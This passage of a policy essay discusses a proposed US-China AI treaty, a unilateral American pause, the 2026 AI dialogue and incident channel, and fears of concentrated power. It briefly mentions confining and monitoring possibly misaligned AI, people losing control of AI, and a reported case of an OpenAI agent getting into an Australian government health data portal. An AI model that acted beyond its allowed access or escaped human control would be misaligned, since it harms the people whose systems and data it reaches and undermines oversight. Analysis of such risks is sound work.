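Plan A has a time limit because international agreements tend not to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. A country could hide the missing 1.5% of its chips, but the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's model, the time to catch a cheater shrinks as computing power grows, so an agreement might be hard to sustain for even a few years.

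Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can solve the alignment problem so easily, because the first models able to help might not be good enough to solve it and more capable ones might themselves be misaligned. Plan A would confine the models and monitor them closely while they work, so it depends on people spending years in control of AI as clever as the best scientists. The draft treaty depends on two rival governments keeping a ban for decades. Neither has been done before. One advantage of Plan A is that both governments would have growing economies to lose if the deal collapsed.

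### Should the United States stop first?

In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants democratic governments to seek coordination with China while keeping their export controls. In September he had cautioned that such coordination should go only as far as is possible and that governments should take seriously the difficulty of verifying it.

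Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much safety work the American lead allows time for. Amodei expects a year or two of slower progress to be enough, which would make a deal with China helpful but not essential. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, in which case the United States needs a deal and has to decide whether stopping first makes one more likely.

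Chinese leaders could read an American pause as a sincere warning, a trick or a chance to catch up. They would have a reason to drag out talks, because each month of delay would shrink the American lead. Washington could reduce that risk by announcing how long it would wait and what it wanted in return. A complete three-month stop would take less than half of a seven-month lead, and Chinese inspectors could confirm it if the Americans let them in. Such a pause would be more like Kennedy's 1963 offer to stop atmospheric nuclear tests as long as other states did the same than Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally.

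China may also be less eager to race than many Americans assume. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. They point out that the United States might lose such a race, that either side might start a war if it thought the other was pulling ahead, and that people might lose control of AI altogether. If they are right, an early pause is less risky than Amodei thinks. If they are wrong, the United States would lose some months before falling back on Plan B, which could be serious if the dangerous capabilities are close.

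China would have its own reasons to agree. Its leaders may also fear losing control of AI, and because China is behind, it would benefit from a deal that froze or closed the gap.

### The talks so far

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, a first and much smaller step, at their September summit in Washington. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a first meeting by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said the two sides would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The ministry also said it respected Washington's choice of the term "super intelligence", but did not adopt it.

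The dialogue between the US and China had begun by 11 November, according to remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release and keeping them under human control. They were still setting up the incident channel. Neither government has announced anything that would limit training or let inspectors into a data centre.

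The US and China also have to decide which incidents to report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one kind could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already got into one of its government health data portals. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they share it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

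Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly all the relationship now allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Scher and colleagues recommend AI hotlines between the two governments as an early step towards a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the nuclear test ban treaty, but they had already been negotiating over tests for almost five years. The AI talks are only starting, and Trump says he opposes slowing down.

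### Rivalry and concentrated power

Export controls can make an agreement harder to reach. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a deal preserving a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. The concessions that could win China over, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Better inspections wouldn't settle the disagreement over which country should be ahead.

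Supporters of Plan A answer that AI could make both countries so much richer that they needn't fight over the gains. That may persuade economists more than military leaders, since a country can become much richer and still fall behind its rival. But controls can also help in a negotiation, because the United States can offer to relax them. The draft treaty would similarly let members trade chips under supervision and deny them to countries that stay out, which would give a country that joined to get chips a reason to stay.

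Other critics fear that controls and treaties would concentrate power. The draft would give two governments vetoes over the world's AI research and a list of the people capable of doing it, which governments could use to watch or silence them. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. They would limit the new powers to narrow purposes and put several countries in charge of them. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as spreading the technology's power widely while keeping its changes reversible, and it would let people everywhere use the models.

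The reply is convincing if the alternative is an unchecked race, but smaller countries would still have to trust the United States and China to share. The NPT gives them some reason for doubt. The 1968 treaty commits the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all five still have nuclear weapons.
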